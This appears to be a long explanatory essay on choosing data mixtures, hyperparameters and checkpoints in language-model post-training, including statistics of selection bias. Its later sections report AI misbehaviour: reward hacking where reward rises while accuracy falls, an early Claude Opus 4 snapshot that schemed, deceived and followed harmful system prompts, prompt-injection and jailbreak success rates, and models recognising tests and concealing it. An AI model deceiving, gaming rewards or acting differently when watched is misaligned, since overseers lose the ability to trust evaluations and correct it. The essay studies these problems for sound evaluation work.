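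The effect of that decision is clearest in the weight given to literature. Teams usually limit how often a source can repeat, because a model learns less from text it has already seen several times. When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit, the search gave more weight to text about software development and less to literature. They concluded that literature had received a larger share under the tight limit mainly because there wasn't enough of the more useful text. Literature was less useful for those 52 tests, but a team that wanted a model to write good fiction would have chosen other tests, and its search might have shifted weight toward literature instead.

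The researchers also found that the mixture with the best predicted score didn't produce the best model. They got a better one by adding a penalty for straying from the natural proportions of the data. They had to choose the strength of that penalty too. In a later phase of training, the Olmo team found that the optimised proportions for web text did no better than the natural ones, and dropped them as an unnecessary complication.

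Fine-tuning needs a different method, since it starts from a model that already has most of its skills. Li and colleagues first train a model on equal amounts of each domain. They then retrain it with one domain's data cut to a third or a half, or doubled or tripled, and repeat this for every domain. With six domains, that takes 25 short runs. From the results they estimate how the model's loss, its prediction error on held-out examples, depends on the data:

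loss = C × (own data + k × other dataᵅ)^(−β) + E

Data from other domains counts as a smaller amount of the domain's own data, and E is the loss that no amount of data would remove. Returns diminish quickly. For instruction data, the researchers estimated β at 0.051, so doubling the effective data reduces the removable part of the loss by only about 3.5 percent. The method therefore tends to take data away from domains that already have plenty.

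It did so with Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning collection that is about half mathematics. After reweighting, the average score of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 61.1 to 63.8, and its score on a coding test rose from 44.5 to 68.3, but its IFEval score fell from 65.3 to 51.2. The loss on instruction data, the method's own measure of success, had improved even though the model got much worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the collection had too few instruction examples and that the model saw them too often. Giving every domain the same number of tokens, which requires no search, produced an average of 63.6, and for all three models it came within 1.3 points of the method's result.

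By default, the method minimises the sum of the losses and so treats all domains as equally important. Li and colleagues point out that a team can multiply each domain's loss by a weight it chooses. In one experiment they counted only medical questions, and the search recommended a mixture of 67.7 percent general instructions and 32.3 percent medical data. The resulting model was right 76.8 percent of the time, against 76.4 percent for a model trained on medical data alone. The gain is too small to mean much, but it's surprising that replacing two thirds of the medical data did no harm. An automatic search is good at correcting people's guesses about how to reach a target, but the team still sets the target through its choice of weights, even if it leaves them all at 1.

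### Screening data for traits

Mixture searches optimise test scores and losses, which are weak evidence of whether a dataset will make a model flattering or malicious. In 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a method that addresses this more directly. According to VentureBeat, the researchers start with a short description of a trait, such as "evil". An automated process then writes questions for the model and pairs of instructions, one telling it to show the trait and the other telling it not to. As the model responds, the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They average the activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't. The result is a persona vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the trait.

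Researchers can use the vector to examine a dataset before training on it. A measure called projection difference estimates how far the data will push the model along the direction of the trait. In experiments with open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it strongly predicted how behaviour changed after training. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character*, the work focused on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts, and the method identified harmful examples that looked harmless to people and that a judge model had missed. This gives the method an advantage over reading samples by hand, and it would also let a team reject a dataset without training a model on it.

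It's less clear how far the results extend beyond the traits the researchers tested. For instance, data that pushes a model away from sycophancy may not make it candid, though a team might assume it will. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes later work that didn't rely on this kind of assumption. That work used ten vectors for five broad personality traits, one for each end of each trait.

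*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that opposite traits produce opposite shifts in a model's activations. Its researchers fine-tuned 24 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each towards a different trait, and measured how the activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. Roughly half the size of each shift came from a drift common to all the versions. Even after the researchers removed this drift, versions that behaved in opposite ways didn't have opposite shifts. The experiment used one model and didn't test persona vectors, which come from contrasting responses rather than fine-tuning. Still, a team that wants to know whether its data will make a model more candid would do better to build a vector for candour and check it against the model's behaviour than to reverse a vector for the opposite trait.

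After screening, staff have to decide what to do with a dataset that scores badly. Customer-service conversations might make a model both more sycophantic and more patient, and the projection difference doesn't show whether the gain in patience outweighs the added sycophancy. Staff could discard the data, remove the worst examples, or keep everything and use what the researchers call preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model during training so that the model learns less of the trait itself. Someone also has to choose and describe the traits before screening begins. A vector built from a description of sycophancy as excessive praise might miss data that teaches a model to give in whenever a user objects, and a team that didn't think to describe condescension would have no vector for it.

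## Setting hyperparameters and choosing a checkpoint

The same data can produce many different models, depending on the learning rate, the number of epochs and when training stops. Developers have little theory to guide these choices, so they train several versions, score the checkpoints and keep one. However, the scores are often too noisy to show which checkpoint is best.

### How the Olmo team chose its checkpoints

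The Olmo team tried four learning rates in parallel when fine-tuning its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each run made two passes over the data and took 36 hours on 256 graphics processors (GPUs). At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* assumes in its cost estimate, the four runs cost about $74,000, and each further learning rate would have added more than $18,000. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming its choice.

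It shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark score, asked each one its vibe-test questions, and then merged two that had been trained with different learning rates. In preference training it again shortlisted checkpoints by score and asked the same questions, but varied the amount of data as well as the learning rate.

The team's choices were more complicated for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. Preference training tends to make responses longer, because the preferred response in each pair is usually the longer one. So the team prepared several versions of the data, each with a different limit on how much the two responses in a pair could differ in length. It picked the best-scoring checkpoint for each limit, then chose among those by vibe test and by weighing scores against length.

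According to *Olmo 3*, the team took two candidates into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. It then ranked the new checkpoints by average score. When two were tied, it gave more weight to tests on which longer responses don't help, so that it wouldn't favour a long-winded model. Finally, it ran another vibe test to look for faults that the benchmarks might miss. This order is sensible, but the team still had to decide what counted as a tie and how much benchmark performance to give up for a better impression.

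The Olmo 3 team trained both sizes of Olmo 3 Instruct with response limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The limit had little effect on benchmark scores, but when staff tried the models in an internal demo, they noticed undesirable behaviour in the small model with the higher limit and in the large model with the lower one. The team released the small model with the 8,000-token limit and the large model with the 16,000-token limit.

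Hugging Face varied the learning rate and the number of epochs for SmolLM3 and found that the average score hid much of their effect. Training for five epochs instead of one raised the average by only a few points, but it nearly doubled the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, when the model reasoned before answering. The learning rate also mattered much more on some tests than others. A team that looked only at the average could have stopped after one epoch and missed the gain in coding.

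Five epochs wouldn't necessarily suit another model. The Olmo team stopped at two to avoid overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The team's data already repeated many mathematics problems up to 16 times with different responses, so after two epochs the model had trained on some problems 32 times. Epochs are therefore a poor unit for comparing different teams' training.

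### Merging checkpoints

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two checkpoints. The merged model has the weights

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team chooses. If λ is 0.5, a weight of 0.8 in one checkpoint and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.7. The calculation needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the originals.

Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model often produced a better model than the best single one. They called the method "model soups". Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from their starting point, and models partway between the fine-tuned checkpoints usually work too. Averaging also cancels some of the changes that come from chance, such as the order of the examples. Averaging two models that started from different random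 weights would usually produce nonsense, because nothing makes a given weight do the same job in both.

A team that can't tell which of two learning rates is better can merge the models trained with each by averaging their weights, rather than choosing one. The merged model may answer badly even if both originals answered well, so the team has to score it and talk to it too.

### When to stop

The two releases of the large Olmo 3 reasoning model, at 750 and 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, show how much the stopping point matters. The table gives five of the scores that *Olmo 3* reports for both releases and the two earlier training stages.

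| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference training had raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but by step 2,300 the model had lost all of that gain. The safety score barely moved in the earlier stages, then rose by 14.8 points between the two releases. In its written summary, the team mentions the fall on AlpacaEval but overlooks the change in safety, describing most of the other benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as "largely unchanged".

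Most developers would probably prefer the later checkpoint, but it isn't better for every purpose. Someone building a companion for casual conversation might reasonably choose the earlier one, or even the model from before reinforcement learning. The Olmo team releases intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can make this choice, which only the developer can make for a closed model.

Money also influenced when training stopped. The extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price, and ended only because computing power ran short. If it had run short a week earlier, version 3.1 would have been a somewhat different model, for reasons unrelated to how anyone wanted it to behave.

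Researchers also have to choose when to stop preference training. The Olmo team made a single pass over its preference data, so the size of the dataset determined how long training lasted. More data didn't always help, and *Olmo 3* describes early stopping as important at this stage, so the team treated dataset size as a hyperparameter.

A team can also decide to discard its last stretch of training. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the pretraining of Soofi S on about 27 trillion tokens. In a final stage of about 0.3 trillion tokens, they lowered the learning rate to zero. The checkpoints from this stage showed no clear improvement on benchmarks, so they discarded them and continued from the earlier stage. The same decision arises after any long run, not only in pretraining. Developers rarely report it, because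 they have little reason to publicise training that they threw away.

### Reward overoptimisation

More reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at what the reward is supposed to measure, a problem called reward overoptimisation. The reward only approximates what developers want, so with enough training a model may learn responses that score well without being good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments to follow a model through training would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained language models to score well on the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but later the large model's score fell while the smaller models' scores kept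 rising.

They described the distance between the trained model and its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over responses. For reinforcement learning, quality as judged by the large reward model followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are numbers estimated from the experiments. Quality peaks when d equals e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for instance, quality rises to about 1.8 when d is 4.5, falls to 1.1 when d is 9, and is back where it started when d is about 12. Larger reward models generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

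The formula shows why a team might want to stop early, but the team can't use it alone to decide when, because estimating α and β requires a measure of quality that the team trusts more than the reward. A team that has such a measure can watch it directly. Developers often added a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which Gao and his co-authors found had much the same effect as stopping sooner.

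In those experiments, a learned reward model supplied the whole reward. Newer pipelines also use programs that check mathematics or run code, and these are harder to exploit. *Olmo 3* reports that the team removed the distance penalty and saw no overoptimisation or instability as a result. The team did see overoptimisation when it trained on a single domain. Those runs earned higher rewards in their own domain than the mixed-domain run did but scored no better on benchmarks, so reward would have been a misleading basis for choosing between the runs.

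Checking answers with a program doesn't solve the problem if the model can earn reward in other ways. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports training a small model to answer questions by searching documents. The reward combined correctness with other measures, including how the model searched. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward, or the last one, would have meant keeping a less accurate model. Verma's remedy was to make the additional rewards depend on a correct answer.

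It's less clear whether the fall in Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score counts as overoptimisation. The model may have learned to write chat responses that score well with the judge used in training, which differs from AlpacaEval's judge. Training on mathematics and precise instructions may also have changed how it writes. Either way, the 2022 formula's single peak is too simple for a model with many purposes, because chat quality can start to fall while safety and mathematics are still improving.

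### How much scores vary by chance

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model's score can change each time the same benchmark is run. The Olmo team measured this variation by running each of its benchmarks three times on 14 models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.5 points. The figure was 1.2 for AlpacaEval and 0.9 for IFEval, but only 0.2 for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

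The difference between two scores varies more than either score does. For two single runs on GPQA, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points, so a checkpoint that leads by two points may well be no better. By the same calculation, the 5.1-point drop on AlpacaEval between the two releases of Olmo 3 is nearly three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

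Running a test several times reduces this noise, but a score also depends on which questions are in the test. Each year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. *Olmo 3* averages 32 attempts at each, which brings the standard deviation down to about 0.5. That figure describes how much the score would vary if the model tried the same problems again, and it indicates little about how the model would do on 30 new ones. The first release of the large reasoning model scored 76.8 on the 2024 problems and 72.5 on the 2025 problems.

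Better measurement takes more computing power. The Olmo team used between 10 and 20 percent of its computing budget for evaluation while developing its recipe on the smaller model.

### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Noise does particular harm when a team picks the highest score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. A team scores each one on its own set of 300 questions. The standard error of a score is

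√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.

If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 percent and are tested on 300 questions, some will score higher than others by chance. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning checkpoint will score about 54.4 percent, which is 4.4 points above its true accuracy. With only 36 questions, the standard error is 8.3 points, and the winner will look about 13 points better than it is.

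This overestimate is selection bias, which can occur even when the test is sound and the team is honest. The winner is no worse than the other models, but the team would be wrong to trust its score. If the team tests it on 300 new questions, the score will probably fall back towards 50 percent, and the team may wrongly conclude that something has gone wrong since the first test.

The bias also grows with the number of candidates, though slowly. With 150 equally good candidates, the top scorer on a 300-question test would score about 7.6 points above its true accuracy.

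In practice, a team gives every checkpoint the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. If the test has many easy questions, all ten scores go up together and the ranking doesn't change. Only luck that differs between checkpoints can affect which one scores highest. Suppose any two of the ten checkpoints are both right or both wrong on 90 percent of the questions. At 50 percent accuracy, their results have a correlation of 0.8. The bias is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, which reduces it from 4.4 points to about 2.0.

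Testing checkpoints on the same questions also makes it easier to detect a real difference between them. Suppose two checkpoints have true accuracies of 50 and 52 percent. If each answers a separate set of 300 questions, the better one scores higher about 69 percent of the time. If they answer the same 300 questions and are both right or both wrong on 90 percent of them, it scores higher about 86 percent of the time. With only 36 shared questions, that figure falls to about 65 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

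### Whether choosing beats keeping the last checkpoint

A team might therefore do just as well to keep the last checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs. They used seven families and sizes of open model, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained most configurations three times with different random seeds. Each run used around 2,700 training examples in mathematics or commonsense reasoning and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps.

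In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst. But some of that gap is noise, and a team can benefit from the rest only if it can predict which checkpoint will do best on new questions.

The usual early-stopping rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the model's prediction error on the validation set. In the 75 runs, checkpoints chosen this way were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 1.32 points.

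Loss can mislead because it depends on confidence as well as correctness. Take ten yes-or-no questions. One checkpoint gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on six of them and 0.4 on the other four, so it gets six right. Its loss, the average of −ln(probability of the right answer), is 0.67. A later checkpoint gives the right answer 0.95 on seven questions and 0.02 on three. It gets seven right, but its loss is 1.21 because it was so confident about its three mistakes. Choosing by loss would favour the less accurate checkpoint. (Chang and colleagues didn't investigate whether this is what happened in their runs.)

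The researchers also tried two rules that use the model's written answers. One picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The other, which needs no answer key, finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints in a run, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The table compares each rule with keeping the last checkpoint, in points of accuracy on separate test questions, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The first column covers 60 mathematics runs, and the second covers 12 additional commonsense runs for which the researchers fixed their method before training began.

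| Rule | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Both answer-based rules clearly beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat always keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation set. A paper that compared the rules only with validation loss could truthfully report an improvement, even though keeping the last checkpoint might have worked equally well.

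Increasing the number of mathematics validation questions from 32 to about 300 improved the results of choosing checkpoints by their number of correct answers by 0.32 points. With 32 questions, this rule did 0.31 points worse on average than using the last checkpoint, although the interval just included zero. The extra questions may therefore have done little more than offset the harm of choosing with too few.

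In a separate analysis, Chang and colleagues showed selection bias directly. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that did best on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other half.

Selection could still help, since the interval from −0.33 to +0.35 includes gains of about a third of a point, which might matter to a team competing for a place on a leaderboard. The average also combines gains and losses. Choosing by correct answers did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and worse in 10, though these differences could be due to chance.

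The researchers don't claim that their findings hold for all training. Their runs were short, their datasets were small, and they tested only accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions. In most runs the learning rate also fell steadily towards zero, which probably helps the last checkpoint because the weights have had time to settle. Reinforcement learning is less stable, and the last checkpoint can be a poor default. Verma's search model, for example, became less accurate as training went on.

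Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared rules for selecting checkpoints in reinforcement learning. They trained three models of at most 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints per run. Their own rule needs no validation set. It picks the checkpoint that earned the highest reward on the hardest few percent of recent training questions, with difficulty measured by the model's uncertainty.

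Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their rule consistently finds stronger checkpoints, but the evidence is weaker than "consistently" suggests. For models trained on grade-school mathematics, they report average scores on four harder tests, which gives 12 comparisons. Their rule beat the last checkpoint in 8 of them, while choosing by reward on a validation set beat it in 6 and lost in 6. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between random seeds, and one of the tests has only 50 problems, so a single answer changes the score by two percentage points. The rule may well be useful, especially since it takes almost no compute to run. However, they also set the percentage of hard questions separately for each model, so anyone who adopts the rule has another hyperparameter to choose.

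### Small tests and private variants

Verma gives an example of a team selecting a checkpoint on too few questions. The project compared checkpoints of its 4-billion-parameter search model on about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint, at step 750, scored 66.7 percent on a trivia test and 41.7 percent on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent. A published 7-billion-parameter model had scored 65.6 percent on the trivia test, so the larger sample moved the project's model from slightly ahead to ten points behind.

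Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped places on the larger test. The version that had looked best overall remained the best, so the small test had led the team to the right family of checkpoints but overstated how good it was. The 11-point fall could have happened by chance, since the standard error on 36 questions is large enough for even a checkpoint not picked for its high score to drop that much. But the team had picked the checkpoint with the highest score, so selection bias made a fall likely.

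Verma recommends using at least 500 questions to choose a checkpoint, because the margin of error on a score near 50 percent is then 4.4 points, compared with 16.3 points for 36 questions. The advice is good, but Verma is mistaken to infer from the 4.4-point margin that 500 questions are enough to detect a 5-point gap between two checkpoints, because that margin applies to a single score. If the checkpoints answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference would be about 6.2 points, so a 5-point gap could be due to chance. If they answered the same 500 questions and agreed on 90 percent of them, the margin would be about 2.8 points, which is small enough to detect the gap.

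Adding more questions doesn't fix every problem. Verma has two sets of results for the same model, both with 500 questions per dataset, but one averages 30.8 percent and the other 23.1. That gap is too large to be ordinary noise in a test of that size. Verma suspects a difference in the questions, the instructions for the search tool, the scoring code or the files, but hasn't found it, and so treats the ranking as sound and the average as unresolved. A team that ran its evaluation only once could easily miss a problem like this.

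Public leaderboards can have the same bias on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test several private variants there and publish only the result they liked. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the top one's rating would be, on average, about two standard errors above its true value.

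The variants surely differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. The site's operators also disputed parts of the analysis. New votes after release would correct an inflated rating if the company released the same model it had tested. But a reader who sees one rating can't tell whether it belongs to the only model a company submitted or to the highest-rated of 27.

### What a careful selector does

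A careful team decides how it will choose a checkpoint before it sees any scores. It names a default, which for ordinary fine-tuning can be the last checkpoint, and decides how much better another candidate must score to replace it. It tests all candidates on the same questions and looks at the differences between their scores, since the difference between two candidates is more reliable than either score alone. Before choosing by validation loss or training reward, it checks that these agree with the quality of the model's answers.

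Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints from one run on the same 500 questions. Each checkpoint is about 50 percent accurate, and any two agree on 90 percent of the questions. The top checkpoint leads the last one by 2 points, which is weak evidence that it's better, because the top one would lead by about 1.5 points on average even if all ten were equally good. The team therefore tests just these two on 2,000 new questions, which lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.7 points. If the lead is still 2 points, it's probably real, and the team should switch. If the lead has shrunk to 0.3 points, the team keeps the last checkpoint, which is its default.

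The team should then report its score on the new questions, the number of those questions, and the number of candidates it considered. The candidate count should include merged models and abandoned runs, which the team can count only if it has kept good records of the training. If the team used a safety test to choose among the candidates, it needs a different one to measure how safe the chosen model is.

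A careful team also looks beyond the average score, since five epochs of training can nearly double a coding score and 1,550 extra steps can erase a gain in chat quality. Before talking to the candidates, the team checks that the shortlisted models differ in character, because three neighbouring checkpoints from the same run would give staff little to choose between. The Olmo team, for example, carried forward a checkpoint that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test.

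Often the candidates will still be too close to separate. The team can then merge them, or choose the one that is cheaper to run or gives shorter answers. Lower running costs and shorter answers are good reasons to choose a model, and the team should state them instead of citing a half-point lead.

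## Using alignment tests to choose between checkpoints

Two models can tie on every benchmark and still behave differently in situations that nobody tested, so a team that keeps the cheaper of two tied checkpoints is assuming that both are equally safe. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out examples. Something as trivial as the random seed may then determine which of them the team gets.

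### Equal scores, different behaviour

Seeds affect how safely language models behave. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in generating the responses may explain part of the gap. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. For certain biases, scores were near zero with some seeds and much higher with others, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU varied slightly less.

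In a much larger experiment, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three seeds for each mixture. They put two copies of each model through the same safety training, which produced 150 models. They tested each one on about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when only the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the data differed too.

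The first figure matters most to a team choosing between candidates in post-training, because these usually descend from one pretrained model. It suggests that the candidates share most of their weak points, so a team that rejects one for a weakness may find the same weakness in the one it keeps. Candidates can still differ in how often they fail, and the post-training seed accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the overall failure rate. These results concern refusals in small models, and traits such as honesty might vary more between candidates.

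### What a pass means

Alignment tests check for behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging work or evading oversight. Here, a model is misaligned if it is inclined to behave in these ways, and sound if it isn't. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of misaligned candidates and never flags a sound one. The table shows what happens to 100 candidates from each of two training methods.

| | Method A: 30% misaligned | Method B: 90% misaligned |
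|---|---|---|
| Sound, pass | 70 | 10 |
| Misaligned, fail | 24 | 72 |
| Misaligned, pass | 6 | 18 |
| Misaligned share of those that pass | 6/76 = 8% | 18/28 = 64% |

Passing the same test provides good reassurance about a candidate from method A but very little about one from method B. Someone who knows only that a model passed can't tell how much reassurance that provides.

Because this test never flags a sound model, the share of candidates that are misaligned can be estimated by dividing the failure rate by 0.8. A 24 percent failure rate gives an estimate of 30 percent. A developer that reports one pass but omits the eight candidates that failed before it therefore leaves out some of the best evidence about the model it released.

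### Selecting with a test or training on it

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Matt MacDermott argued that developers should use a misalignment detector to select models but never to train them. He was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either halt development or train against the detector.

In his example, 90 percent of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. The test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, so out of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the one that eventually passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

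If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10 percent. He assumes that a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass, so training would probably hide the misalignment without removing it. He compares two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

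The 50 percent follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10 percent is a guess about how training behaves. He also concedes that selection achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

A reply on the same site, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), objects that neither approach is always better. For any way of training, Bayes' rule gives

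odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | misaligned) / P(pass | sound)

For method A, the odds of misalignment after a pass are 30/70 × 0.2/1, or 6/70. Training on the test probably raises P(pass | misaligned), which makes a pass less informative. But it may also lower the odds of misalignment before the test, especially if it starts while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. Whether this training helps depends on both effects, and MacDermott's example assumes that the odds before the test don't improve.

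The reply also disputes the assumption that each new attempt is independent, because the same people, with the same beliefs about what works, usually design all of them. Suppose a team thinks it is equally likely to be using method A or method B. Each failed candidate is evidence that the team is using method B, so a candidate that passes after earlier failures is more likely to be misaligned. The chance is 23 percent if the first candidate passes, 38 percent if the first fails and the second passes, and 59 percent if three fail before one passes.

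Independence is even less plausible for checkpoints from a single run. Suppose the run has given the model a lasting fault, and each checkpoint's test has a separate 20 percent chance of missing it. If the team tests five checkpoints, there is a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will pass. If 30 percent of runs are misaligned and the team keeps a checkpoint that passes, that checkpoint will be misaligned 22 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if the team had tested only one per run. Benchmark scores have a similar selection bias, but here the bias may lead the team to keep a dangerous model. MacDermott's argument therefore supports discarding the run after a failure, but gives little support to trying the checkpoint saved 50 steps later.

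Discarding runs is expensive. With method A, a team needs an average of 1.3 candidates to get one that passes, and with method B it needs 3.6. Repeating a short fine-tuning run may be affordable, but few companies would repeat months of training because of one failed test.

### Changing the training and testing again

Staff more often look for the cause of a failure, change the training and run the test again. The change may fix the fault or only remove the behaviour that the test detects.

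Staff might alter the training for each of the 24 failed candidates from method A until it passes. If this makes half of them sound and leaves the other half misaligned in ways the test now misses, all 100 candidates pass, but 18 percent are misaligned. That is better than the 30 percent the team would have without a test, but worse than the 8 percent it would get by discarding failures. The test result would be the same if the changes had fixed all 24 candidates or none of them.

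A replacement from method A that passes is sound 92 percent of the time, so changing the training is the better option only if it works more often than that. For method B the figure is only 36 percent, so even a fairly unreliable fix is better than another draw, and a team with a method this bad should work on improving it.

There is some encouraging evidence that optimising a model for alignment tests can improve its behaviour more generally. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, had AI systems devise training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, the strongest methods also improved results on a benchmark that the systems had not optimised for and in audits using longer conversations. However, public benchmarks can already measure all ten failures, so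 the result is weaker evidence about models that behave well because they recognise a test.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's system cards describe this cycle of testing and retraining. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested snapshots (checkpoints) throughout fine-tuning. Early snapshots readily obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and would even help plan terrorist attacks. Staff investigated and found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but doubted that the omission was the sole cause, so they made several other changes too. The final model rarely obeyed such prompts.

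This is a strong argument for acting on test results. A team that only rejected the worst checkpoints and kept looking might never have found the missing data. The fix also addressed an identifiable cause, so it is more credible than a patch that only raises a score.

The same card shows how testing an early snapshot can leave a gap in the evidence about the final model. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed much of this behaviour to the problem with system prompts, which it had not yet fixed. It had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, so it used similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well be correct,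 but repeating Apollo's tests would have provided better evidence, particularly since Anthropic had been using its own tests to guide training.

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports testing throughout post-training. It says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and that many cover behaviour the training doesn't directly target. Anthropic separately tested whether hidden instructions on web pages can hijack the model, using 129 environments that never appear in training. Without extra safeguards, 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

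These precautions stop a model from learning the tests directly, but staff can still use the results to guide their decisions. An alignment test therefore needs the same protection that the Olmo team gave HELMET, which the team kept out of its decisions until it had final checkpoints.

### Models that recognise a test

Most alignment tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could misbehave. A model that realises the situation is fictional may behave better than it would in a real one. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic calls this a major risk and reports that an automated classifier found possible signs of such awareness in 5 of 414 test conversations with the final model.

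Counting remarks isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without commenting on it. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than several earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Anthropic's researchers also examined its internal activity and found cases where it seemed to be aware of a grader but didn't mention it.

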